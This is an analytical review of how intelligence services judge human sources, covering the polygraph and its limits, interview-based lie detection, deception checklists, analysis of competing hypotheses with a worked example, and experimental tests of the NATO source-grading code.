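The label "new source on trial" kept the source's report from the chemical weapons experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff, because MI6 restricts knowledge of a new source while it is still establishing him. These experts were the people best able to find fault with an untested source. One of them, Brian Jones, had objected to the wording of a dossier that the government was about to publish. He thought Iraq had probably continued to make chemical agents but had seen no intelligence that showed it. His superiors overruled him, partly because of the report he was not allowed to read. Senior officials gave that report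 more weight than they should have. By 2005, according to the UK Government, MI6 and the Defence Intelligence Staff had agreed on a procedure for showing such reports to more people when necessary.

The labels also left out much of what an ICD 206 descriptor is supposed to contain. Butler's committee found that the officials who wrote the assessments did not fully know the main informants' access and background, so they could not consider the informants' motives for talking. A caution about opposition links is useful, but readers cannot learn from it whether the informant had ever been near a weapons plant.

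Some evidence supports telling readers more about sources. The committee thought the British assessments of Iraq's nuclear programme were better than those of its chemical and biological programmes, and praised them partly for describing how good the sources seemed to be. However, nuclear programmes are also easier to assess, because more of the equipment has no innocent use. The committee also thought the officials had given too much weight to two reports on which they based a nuclear judgement in May 2001. Both reports came from new sources who lacked direct, current knowledge.

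Ministers could at least read the warnings in the secret assessments, but the public dossier that officials based on those assessments in September 2002 left out many of the warnings. The American rules would not prevent this, since ICD 206 tells agencies to remove sourcing information from anything they intend to publish. Agencies have to protect their sources, and a descriptor as detailed as the one for Curveball could identify a man still living in Baghdad. But they could usually disclose that a judgement rested on one person whom they had never met.

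## The polygraph and the interview, 2003 to 2026

An FBI reviewer who has doubts about an informant can recommend a polygraph. The instrument records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity, and an examiner infers from changes in these whether someone is telling the truth. American agencies have used it on their own staff and on foreign agents. Most of the research concerns criminal suspects and volunteers in mock crimes instead.

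### How an examination works

The fullest independent account of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government by a committee of scientists. An examination begins with an interview that may last from half an hour to two hours or more. The examiner goes over the test questions so that both people understand phrases such as "unauthorized contact" the same way.

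Some examiners then give a demonstration, which sometimes involves a trick. They ask the person to pick a number between three and seven and to deny having picked each number in turn. If the examiner names the right one, the person has more reason to fear the machine.

With the sensors attached, the examiner asks a series of yes-or-no questions and compares the reactions. If one question produces a strong reaction, the examiner tells the person that they seem to have a problem with that subject and asks why. The person may confess, or may have misunderstood the question, in which case the examiner explains it and asks again. The result therefore depends on the interview as well as the instrument.

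In a comparison-question test, the most common kind of polygraph test, the examiner mixes questions about the matter at hand with comparison questions, which should worry an innocent person. If the matter is a missing file, he might ask "Did you take the file home?" and also "Have you ever stolen anything?" He steers people towards answering "no" to the second question, although for most of them this is a lie. An innocent person should react more strongly to the question about stealing, and a guilty one to the question about the file. In another version, which the US Department of Energy used to screen its staff for espionage, the examiner tells people to lie when they answer the comparison questions.

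A weakness in this reasoning is that an innocent person may be more frightened by a question about espionage than by one about petty theft, because a wrong verdict on espionage could end his career. The National Research Council found that the fear of being judged deceptive affects the polygraph's measurements whether or not someone is lying.

A concealed-information test looks for knowledge instead. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone who knows nothing about the burglary has about a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer. The chance of his doing so on four such questions in a row is one in 625, provided that he can't guess the answers and hasn't been told them. Scientists have generally had a higher opinion of this test.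 *A Review of The Polygraph* cites two surveys in which 77% and 72% of respondents considered the test's principles sound.

The test can't be used to screen staff for unknown acts of espionage, because the examiner must already know several details that only someone involved would recognise. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) reports that Japan is the only country that uses the test widely in criminal cases, with about 5,000 tests a year. The paper adds that nobody has established the test's accuracy in real investigations, where a guilty person may not remember the details.

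The concealed information test can only reveal knowledge that someone denies having, so it suits few of the cases in which a service doubts a source. A service that knew a hostile handler's cover name could test whether a suspected double agent recognised it. The test would not help with a suspect defector, who usually claims to know more than the service can check.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

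The National Research Council's committee based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies, all of tests about specific incidents. It concluded that such tests could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" if the people tested had no training in how to beat them. It thought the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in the field, and that accuracy would be even lower when examiners screened employees with general questions about espionage.

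To show what this meant for screening, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than it thought a real screening test could achieve. At that level, a randomly chosen spy would produce a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. An agency can choose how suspicious a chart has to be before someone fails.

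| Threshold for failing | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | about 1 in 200 |
| High, to spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 | about 1 in 20 |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that declared everyone loyal without testing anybody would be right for 99.9%. Passing is also weak evidence of loyalty, because it reduces the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

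Doctors sometimes screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better test for those who test positive. The committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. It advised agencies that insisted on screening to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for punishment.

The polygraph is more useful when a service already has reason to suspect one person. In the earlier example, there was a 30% chance that a hostile government controlled the insider. With the low threshold, a failed test would raise that chance to about 68%, and a pass would lower it to about 9%. But a government that controls a source can prepare him for the test. If preparation allowed him to pass as often as an honest person, a pass would leave the chance at 30%, and a handler who relied on the 9% figure would badly underestimate the risk.

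### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames took a routine polygraph at the CIA on 2 May 1986, about a year after he began selling secrets to Moscow. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said that his job involved recruiting Soviets and that he worried they might approach him in Rome, his next post. The examiner thought Ames had now disclosed what was bothering him, repeated the questions and passed him, describing him as "bright" and "direct".

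When the FBI reexamined the charts in June 1993, it judged that nobody had resolved his reaction to the recruitment question, and that he had also reacted to questions about disclosing secrets. The polygraph may therefore have recorded more than the examiner acted on. However, he was already under suspicion by then, which would have made it easier for the FBI's examiners to see deception in the charts.

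Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba, passed a polygraph in March 1994, when she had been spying for Cuba for about a decade. Cuban intelligence officers had taught her to tense her sphincter muscles at chosen moments, but nobody knows whether this is why she passed.

Such tricks are called countermeasures. In principle, they work because the examiner compares reactions to the important questions with reactions to the others. Someone who tenses a muscle or uses mental effort to produce a strong reaction to "Have you ever stolen anything?" makes his reaction to the question about espionage look small. Laboratory studies have shown that some countermeasures can help liars pass. The National Research Council could not establish whether they would fool an examiner trained to look for them, but thought that people who posed major security threats were the most likely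 to use them well.

The CIA's Cuban double agents are a more worrying case, because the CIA used the polygraph to validate them as sources. *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*, an article on a website that campaigns against the test, quotes Scott Carmichael, who investigated Montes, as writing that "agent after agent defeated CIA polygraph examinations". If each controlled agent had an 80% chance of failing, as in the committee's low-threshold example, three agents would all pass less than 1% of the time. A long run of passes would suggest that the test was much weaker against people prepared by a hostile service. But the CIA would presumably have dropped any agents who failed, so the ones it kept are not a fair sample.

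False alarms also waste investigators' time. In 1988, while looking for the cause of its Soviet losses, the CIA investigated an employee who had trouble getting through routine polygraphs and was spending more than his salary. The money came from his wife's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to the losses, while Ames went on spying.

The best argument for the polygraph is that people believe it works. Some confess during the test, and others may never apply for a sensitive job or may decide against betraying secrets. Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. The National Research Council thought the test probably had some value as a deterrent and a way of getting admissions, whatever its accuracy. That value is likely to be smallest with a double agent, because the service controlling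 him can tell him how the test works.

Even admissions do not always make an agency safer. In 1983 the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, whom it had been training for a posting in Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph. He became bitter and betrayed several CIA operations to the KGB.

After the Montes case, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) recommended, among other things, research on countermeasures, more training for examiners, and a pre-employment polygraph for every Defense Intelligence Agency post with access to top-secret material. By contrast, the Department of Energy reduced the number of employees covered by its testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by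 the Department of Energy*.

### The defenders' figures

Honts and his colleagues, who have a higher opinion of the polygraph, combined 138 datasets on the comparison-question test, containing 11,053 decisions. More than 40% of these datasets appeared too late for the 2003 review. The average result was 0.69 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect accuracy. In 11 typical studies, examiners were right in 86% of cases, excluding inconclusive results.

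The critics had argued that laboratory studies were misleading because volunteers have little to lose. Honts and colleagues found that the test did slightly better when more was at stake, averaging 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in studies of real cases. This suggests that accuracy is not much worse in the field than in the laboratory.

The field studies may overstate the polygraph's accuracy, because most of them relied on confessions to establish who was guilty. In an invented example, police test 100 guilty people on a machine that fails half of them at random. They interrogate the 50 who fail, and 20 confess. A researcher who counts only confirmed cases will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed the test, so a useless machine will seem to catch everyone. The guilty people who passed never appear in the study, because nobody pressed them to confess.

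Honts and colleagues acknowledge that this reliance on confessions is a weakness. They point to two field studies that instead established guilt by testing people in pairs, and got similar results of 0.72 and 0.80. This evidence is useful, but two studies can't settle the matter, and critics dispute the method.

The meta-analysis also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies and not failures. It found no sign that small, unsuccessful studies were missing. But the average was higher in peer-reviewed studies (0.71) than in the others (0.64), which could mean either that better research finds higher accuracy or that journals prefer good results. A search for missing studies also would not reveal the problem with confessions, which affects both large and small studies.

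In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, two leading critics of the polygraph, reviewed the research since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little. They believe the test does better than chance but its error rate is still unknown.

The dispute matters little for screening. Honts and colleagues' average corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.91, almost the same as the 0.90 in the example of the ten spies. Even if they are right, an agency that screens 10,000 people will still have to choose between missing most of the spies and accusing well over a thousand loyal employees. Their analysis also excluded broad pre-employment screening.

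They themselves criticize how some agencies use the test. Honts estimated from government data that 83% of innocent people would go on to face interrogation under the FBI's rules, as one of its instructors described them in court. The bureau worried much more about missing a guilty person than about accusing an innocent one, and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. A handler who hears only that a source "failed" needs to know which rule the examiner applied.

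### Judging people by their manner

Without a machine, people detect lies little better than chance. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people, without special training or aids, tried to tell lies from truth. On average they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Honts and colleagues report that police officers and other professionals are about as accurate, but more inclined to think people are lying.

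On these figures, people judge 47% of liars and 39% of honest speakers to be lying, so a judgment that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If a handler thought there was a 30% chance that his source was lying, an average observer's judgment that the source was lying would raise it only to about 34%.

One popular explanation for why people detect lies poorly is that they look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere think liars avoid eye contact. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested this explanation against another, that liars don't behave very differently from honest people. Training could correct the first problem, but if there is little to see, interviewers have to ask questions that liars and honest people will answer differently.

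### Methods based on what people say

Psychologists have developed several ways to detect lies. *Lie Detection*, a review of the research, concludes that people detect lies better by analysing speech systematically than by watching behaviour, but that the results still fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

In the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer asks for a free account, then asks about the subject of the evidence without revealing it, and only then introduces the evidence gradually. Suppose a service has a hotel record placing its source in Vienna on the same night as an officer of the service he claims to be betraying. If the interviewer asks about the source's travels that month, an honest source might mention Vienna 80% of the time and a controlled one only 20%. With these invented figures, leaving out Vienna would raise the probability that the source is controlled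 from 30% to about 63%. If the interviewer starts by producing the hotel record, nearly every source will admit to the trip and offer an innocent reason for it, so the interviewer will learn much less.

UN inspectors did the opposite when they presented their own figures to Hussein Kamel. The method requires accurate evidence that the source doesn't know about. If the hotel clerk wrote down the wrong date, an honest source will appear to be hiding something. The review calls the support for this method "emerging" and limits it to cases where independent evidence exists.

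An interviewer who uses the verifiability approach asks for details that can be checked, such as the name of a colleague who was present, a card payment or the time of a telephone call. The theory is that liars want to seem forthcoming but avoid details that might expose them, so their accounts contain fewer checkable ones. The approach suits an ordinary alibi better than espionage. An honest secret source may have taken care to leave no trace, and checking with his colleagues could get him arrested. The service running a controlled source can create records for him, as MI5 did when it arranged the postmark on Garbo's letter.

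Cognitive credibility assessment assumes that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. The interviewer makes the task harder, for example by asking for the story in reverse order, encourages the person to say more, and asks questions the person is unlikely to have prepared for. Someone who really worked in an office should be able to sketch it as well as describe it. But a double agent may really have worked there. If the information he passes on is also true, he has to lie only about his loyalty, and making the interview harder will reveal little about that.

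In criteria-based content analysis, an assessor scores a transcript for features that should be more common in memories of real events, such as plentiful detail, unexpected complications, reported conversation and admissions of forgetting. Curveball, who mixed his inventions with real memories of people and places, would probably have scored well on many of these. A mostly true statement can score highly overall even if it contains a false claim.

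The review also describes automated machine-learning methods as promising. These programs find patterns in statements already known to be true or false and look for them in new ones. They need many such statements to learn from, and services have few from defectors. Language models also make written statements harder to assess, whether by hand or by computer. A liar can ask a model to add complications, conversation and small lapses of memory, while an honest person may remove these details by using one to tidy up his account.

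### Interviewing defectors and informants

Several of these methods depend on fine details of speech, which an interpreter can easily lose. The interpreter may shorten a rambling answer, leave out a correction or make a hesitant source sound confident. An assessor would then be scoring the interpreter as much as the source. The Americans received Curveball's words as summaries of translations, so they could not have applied any of these methods properly. A recording in the original language lets someone check the interpretation later.

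Fear and trauma can make an honest source look dishonest. A person who has been through prison or torture may remember events out of order, leave things out or refuse to discuss them. Hartwig and Bond found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying, and a frightened man speaking a foreign language may well seem incompetent. The polygraph has a similar problem. According to the National Research Council, some evidence suggests that truthful people show the reactions expected of liars when others already believe them guilty. This could happen to a defector whom the service suspects of being a plant.

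Rehearsal makes a smooth, consistent story hard to interpret. A hostile service may have drilled its agent for weeks, but a genuine defector may also have told his story many times, to border guards, immigration officials and lawyers. Asking unexpected questions is more useful than asking for the same account again.

A source who wants asylum or money may supply more of whatever interests the interviewer, perhaps without intending to deceive. Asking neutral questions reduces this risk. It also helps to have someone other than the interviewer decide on asylum or payment, and to pay sources for access or effort instead of dramatic claims.

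Coercion makes all of this worse, because a person under enough pressure may say whatever will end it. Experiments have found that people, including police officers and polygraph examiners, cannot tell true confessions from false ones, so an interviewer can't count on identifying the false ones afterwards. An international group of experts published the Méndez Principles, named after the former UN special rapporteur on torture Juan Méndez, in 2021. The principles reject coercion and recommend interviews based on rapport and legal safeguards. The CIA's experience with Nosenko supports this approach, since friendly questioning achieved more than years of isolation.

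## Deception checklists and competing hypotheses, 1999 to 2026

An analyst who never meets a source cannot ask him unexpected questions or see how he reacts when shown a hotel record. American and British analysts instead learn structured methods for judging written reports, including checklists for suspected deception and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a way of comparing explanations.

### Four checklists

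The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*, an online guide, credits the checklists to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst who described them in a handbook. The table gives typical questions for each. Several of them also appear in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) or the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008).

| Checklist | Typical questions |
|---|---|
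| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | What would the adversary gain by deceiving the service? How could it deliver false information? What would it have to give away to make the story believable? What would it lose if the service found out? Can it tell whether the service believes the story? |
| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has this adversary deceived people before? Does this case resemble those? If not, what has changed that would explain a new method? |
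| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Does the adversary know about the source or have power over him? Did he have direct access to what he reports? What are his motives and his record? |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Did he see it himself, or hear it second- or third-hand? Is the translation accurate? Does other evidence agree with the report? Is anything missing that the analyst should expect to see? |

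The answers under MOM and POP will be much the same for every source from one country, so they can't distinguish a genuine defector from a false one, as the Nosenko case showed. These two checklists are better for estimating how common deception is likely to be before the analyst considers a particular source.

Curveball shows a different problem, which is that a source can have his own motive to lie. He wanted asylum. An analyst who asked only about the adversary's motive might have felt reassured, because the Iraqi government had little reason to invent weapons that it denied having. The questions about Curveball's access and about evidence that conflicted with his story would have been more useful.

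In another online guide, Dustin K. MacDonald suggests considering deception when analysts would have to change their key assumptions to believe a report. Extra scrutiny makes sense then, because a deceiver usually wants to change somebody's mind. But true reports can also contradict a key assumption, as Cuban refugees' reports of missiles did in 1962.

The Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts to consider deception while they checked the source and the information, because they too often left it for a separate review. It also wanted them to record their doubts about each report so that they wouldn't forget them. One of its questions is whether the handler added details, such as map coordinates for a village that the source only mentioned. These questions might have helped the agency's human intelligence branch a few years earlier, when it was distributing Curveball's reports.

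### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, who compared the CIA's studies of Nosenko, developed ACH for particularly difficult intelligence problems. He thought most analysts picked the answer that seemed likeliest, looked for evidence that supported it, and stopped when they found enough. They then failed to notice that much of the same evidence supported other answers too. His procedure has eight steps:

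1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different backgrounds.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and things that should have happened but did not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
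4. Reword, add or combine hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Consider each hypothesis in turn and try to disprove it. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Recheck the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask whether somebody could have manipulated them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that seem improbable.
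8. State in advance what future events would change the conclusion.

The most important idea is diagnosticity, Heuer's term for how much an item of evidence helps an analyst choose between the hypotheses. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but learns little about which illness he has. In Bayesian terms, the temperature's likelihood ratio between one illness and another is close to 1.

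Heuer also distinguished an unproven hypothesis from a disproved one. Analysts often dismiss deception because they see no sign of it, but a competent deceiver would leave few signs. His example was India's nuclear tests in May 1998, which surprised the American intelligence agencies after they had reported no indication that India would test soon. An analyst using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was hiding preparations for a test, and would have asked whether American intelligence could have detected them.

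This advice has a risk that the CIA knew well from the Nosenko case. If a lack of evidence never counts against deception, nobody can ever clear a source. But Heuer allowed analysts to reject deception after a systematic search found no evidence of it.

### A worked matrix

Suppose a man who says he is a technician at a data centre tells an AI inspectorate that the owner is secretly training a large model there. His report may be true. He may be honestly mistaken, and the chips may be running permitted models for customers. Or a rival government may have planted the story.

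In the matrix below, C means consistent, I means inconsistent and N means neutral. The invented figures are the probabilities of seeing each item of evidence if the hypothesis were true, which Heuer allowed analysts to add.

| Evidence | True | Honest mistake | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is very detailed, with shift times and numbers of chips | C (0.8) | N (0.4) | C (0.8) |
| The equipment he describes could train a large model | C (0.9) | C (0.9) | C (0.9) |
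| The site has used a steady amount of electricity, day and night, for ten weeks | C (0.9) | I (0.3) | C (0.6) |
| He puts the cooling plant where an old published plan shows it, but the owner moved it before he says he started work | I (0.05) | I (0.05) | C (0.5) |

If the inspectors start by treating the three hypotheses as equally likely, the first two items, detail and technical plausibility, raise the probability that the report is true from 33% to 40%. They raise the probability that it is planted by the same amount, because a rival government can give its source plenty of detail and have its own engineers check that the story is technically sound. The two items are slight evidence against an honest mistake, but they do not help the inspectors distinguish a true report from a good plant.

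CIA analysts relied on both when they defended Curveball. Heuer explained part of the attraction in a chapter on bias, noting that vivid, concrete information influences people more than its value as evidence justifies.

The electricity use raises the probability that the report is true to about 55%, against 36% that a rival planted it. This evidence counts less against a planted report than against a mistake, because a careful rival would choose a site where the electricity use fitted the story. But the report gets the location of the cooling plant wrong. A technician should know the location, while someone working from published plans could easily make that error. This raises the probability that the report was planted to 85% and lowers the probability that it is true to 13%.

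The conclusion now depends almost entirely on when the owner moved the cooling plant, so the inspectors should check that date in step 6. If the date is wrong and they must remove the item, the report is again more likely to be true than planted. They should also return to step 4 and add a fourth hypothesis, that the man made up the story himself for money or asylum. A lone fabricator might have copied the same old plan, so the inspectors can't use this item to tell him from a rival's agent.

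An analyst who counts the inconsistent items, as in step 5, finds one against a true report, two against an honest mistake and none against a plant. The count and the probabilities give the same ranking here, but only because the three hypotheses started out equally likely. Suppose the inspectors have good reason to think that just 2% of such reports are plants, and that the rest are split equally between true reports and honest mistakes. The same evidence then leaves a 70% chance that the report is true and a 19% chance that it is planted, but the count still ranks the plant first.

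Counting is especially misleading when one hypothesis is deception. A skilled deceiver could have produced almost any evidence, so the column for the hypothesis that the source is a plant tends to fill with Cs, for "consistent". Heuer said the count gives only a rough ranking and insisted that the analyst must make the decision, not the matrix.

### Tests with intelligence analysts

In 1999 Heuer described the analysis of competing hypotheses as a "proven process", but there were few published tests of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared the method with less formal approaches in January 2000 and found it had a significant advantage. After the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, a 2004 law made structured techniques compulsory in American intelligence work, and most analysts' training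 came to include them.

A larger test followed in Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). The researchers randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, into two equal groups. One group received ACH training and had to use it. The other used whatever approach it liked and received the training afterwards.

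Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers told them what share of the population each tribe made up and how common 12 characteristics were in each one. For example, 90% of the people in each of two tribes were under 40, compared with 10% in each of the other two. The best answer, calculated with Bayes' rule, was a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

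| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between ratings of each clue's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random answers would have produced an average error of 33 points, so both groups did poorly. The differences in the first two rows could have arisen by chance, but the difference in the third row, which favours ACH, was too large for that. Analysts who considered each clue against every hypothesis became much better at recognising which clues mattered, but their final probabilities were no more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the analysts lost the benefit when they added up the clues that were inconsistent with each hypothesis.

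The researchers illustrate how crude that addition is. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against B. They all give one point for a mild inconsistency, but have different thresholds for giving two. All three score A at 5, but they may score B at 6, 5 and 3 respectively. The first will then consider A more likely, the second will call it a tie and the third will prefer B, although they agree about the evidence.

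Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging all 50 sets was simpler and worked better, reducing the error from 23 points to 9. Three analysts were enough to get most of the gain from averaging. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, so much of this improvement came from smoothing out extreme figures. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random answers did not do.

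*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 people. Only three of the 25 ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Ten of the ACH users skipped the check on how far their conclusion depended on a few items of evidence, and only five followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave a scorable answer.

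These results partly reflect how people used ACH after half a day of training, and better training might help. But an intelligence service that adopts ACH will also rely on people who skip steps.

### Uncertain informants and repeated evidence

The tribe experiment left out the main difficulty with human sources, which is judging whether they are lying. The researchers told the analysts that the man had taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used less reliable evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. Each file contained a background check and claims from two informants, marked with the letter-and-number grades.

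There was no right answer, so the researchers measured whether people's judgements were consistent. ACH users did no better than the others. In both groups, the probabilities for the two possibilities added up to more than 100%, and people revised their probabilities much less than their own estimates of the informants' reliability required. Some files came in pairs, with the gang and street-artist claims swapped. ACH users' answers differed by an average of 22 points between paired files and the others' by 18, a gap on the edge of statistical significance.

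ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim from an informant who is as likely to be wrong as right should not favour either hypothesis, but the researchers estimated that it had about 30% of the influence of a claim that was certain to be right. At that rate, three such informants could almost cancel out one who was certain to be right. The estimate is rough, because the reliability of the evidence explained only about 6% of the variation in people's ratings. The researchers did not measure this error in the other group, so they could not tell whether ACH had caused it.

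Karvetski and Mandel report that in another experiment, which they published with Irwin in 2020, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. This is a serious weakness for detecting circular reporting. Heuer's steps do not include tracing two reports to a common origin, so an analyst may enter the same claim in two rows and count it twice.

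The order in which evidence arrives can also affect how people weigh it. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH reduced neither this effect nor people's tendency to favour what they already believed. Order matters with a controlled source because the service behind him decides what to send first. MI5's double agents, for example, began with months of true reports.

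In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, Wilcox and Mandel (2024) examined six experiments and concluded that ACH had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, though parts of it might be useful. They advised intelligence organisations not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel had helped run several of the experiments, so tests by researchers not involved in the dispute would be valuable.

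### The defenders' replies

Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages and a complete list of answers. Mandel and colleagues expected this objection and saw no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. Their reply is persuasive for the later steps, in which analysts weigh evidence, but less persuasive for the first step, listing hypotheses, because the researchers had supplied all four and nearly everyone in both groups listed them. An experiment of this kind cannot show whether ACH would prompt analysts to consider an explanation they had overlooked, such as that the source was a fabricator who wanted asylum.

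Heuer's other argument was that the matrix leaves a record. A colleague who disagrees with the analyst's conclusion can find the exact item on which they differ. This would be an advantage even if the method did not improve the analyst's own judgement. At the CIA's meeting about Curveball in December 2002, for example, a matrix might have made it obvious that most of the supporting evidence was just as consistent with fabrication.

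None of these experiments gave finished matrices to other analysts and counted the mistakes they found. Dhami and colleagues came closest, by checking whether each analyst's conclusion followed from his own working. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their matrix. Anyone who relied on one of those matrices to explain the conclusion would have been misled.

Yet the researchers could find the mismatches only because the analysts had written down their reasoning. They could compare conclusions with written reasoning for all 25 ACH users but for only 16 of the others, and in those 16 cases the two always matched. The matrix therefore seems to leave more for a second person to check, though this helps only if someone checks it.

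### Whether the deception checklists work

The experiments on ACH did not test the four deception checklists. Mandel and colleagues complained that intelligence organisations had adopted most structured techniques because they looked sensible, with little effort to find out whether they worked. The same appears to be true of the checklists. Speakers at a National Academies workshop on behavioural techniques for intelligence work discussed several ways of detecting deception, along with other methods, and none had been carefully evaluated in the field.

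A fair test would need files on both genuine and controlled sources whose true loyalties historians have since established. Half the analysts would use the checklists and half would not, and none should recognise the cases. The researchers would have to count the genuine sources whom analysts wrongly suspected as well as the controlled ones they caught, because the checklists may make analysts more suspicious of everyone. As in polygraph screening, if controlled sources were rare, even a fairly accurate method could lead a service to drop several genuine sources for each controlled one it removed.

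## The grade retested and its proposed replacements, 2019 to 2025

Researchers have tested the letter-and-number grade more than the deception checklists, but most of the early experiments came from the US Army, which kept the grade despite them. Since 2019 a group of psychologists has studied it again. David Mandel, who helped run several of the tests of ACH, is an author of all three of the group's main papers, so the new evidence does not come from independent teams.

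### One number instead of two grades

In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019), Daniel Irwin and Mandel objected that labels such as "usually reliable" mean different things to different people. They also pointed out that a source's reliability can vary greatly with the subject and the circumstances in which he talks. Yet the NATO definitions do not cover whether he saw something himself or only heard about it, or whether he is competent to judge it.

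Irwin and Mandel argued that officers often choose B2, the grade on 74% of the rated reports in the Army's 1968 exercise, because it is an "accountability sweet spot" that lets them recommend a report without seeming overconfident or uncritical. If this is right, clearer definitions will not stop officers from choosing B2, because the incentive will remain.

They proposed replacing the grades with a numerical probability that the information is accurate, much as Samet had in 1975. A cautious officer could still write 75% on every report, but if the service later learned that only half of those reports were true, it could show him how far off his estimates were, which it can't do with a B2.

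A single probability causes trouble when a reader has to combine reports. In the earlier example, an insider's report raised the probability of a secret training run from 2% to 29%. Suppose two officers each receive such a report, from insiders independent of each other, and each marks it 29%. Together the reports should raise the probability to 89%, but the reader cannot work this out from the two figures, because both include the same low starting estimate. He might average them and stay at 29%. To combine the reports, he needs the starting estimate of 2% and the likelihood ratio of 20 as separate figures.

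Aviezer Tucker makes a related complaint in *From Unreliable Sources*, that the code lists the letter and the number without combining them. He equates the letter with the probability of the report if the claim is true, and the number with the probability of the claim before the report. These matches are only approximate, because a letter doesn't indicate how often the source would make the same report if the claim were false, and Tucker himself notes that a 1 depends on confirmation, which is new evidence rather than a starting estimate.

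Irwin and Mandel also wanted officers to revise their assessments as new information arrives. If the source who confirmed a report turns out to have copied it, the report will keep its grade of 1 in the files until somebody changes it. But revision helps only if readers act on it. Two experiments tested how analysts used new information about their sources' reliability. Analysts seemed less likely to change their judgements much in the experiment that gave them more reports to read. That experiment also used a finer scale of reliability, so the amount of reading may not fully explain the difference.

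They also proposed closer contact between collectors, who know how a source came to talk, and analysts, who know what other evidence there is. But MI6 had weakened its checks by putting the people who ran agents in the same teams as those who checked the agents' reports. Contact carries less risk when analysts ask collectors about facts, such as who translated the conversation, than when they ask whether the source is any good.

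### How analysts read the grades

In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues report two small experiments with a total of 57 intelligence analysts. The analysts used the grade given to a piece of information to judge how likely it was to be accurate, and saw some grades twice. The researchers found no evidence that analysts gave more weight to either the letter or the number, whereas Samet's captains had given the number about twice as much weight as the letter. The researchers also reported that analysts were more consistent when the two halves of a grade matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1.

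Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) followed with a larger study, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, which tested 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades with no report attached: A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. For each grade, they rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

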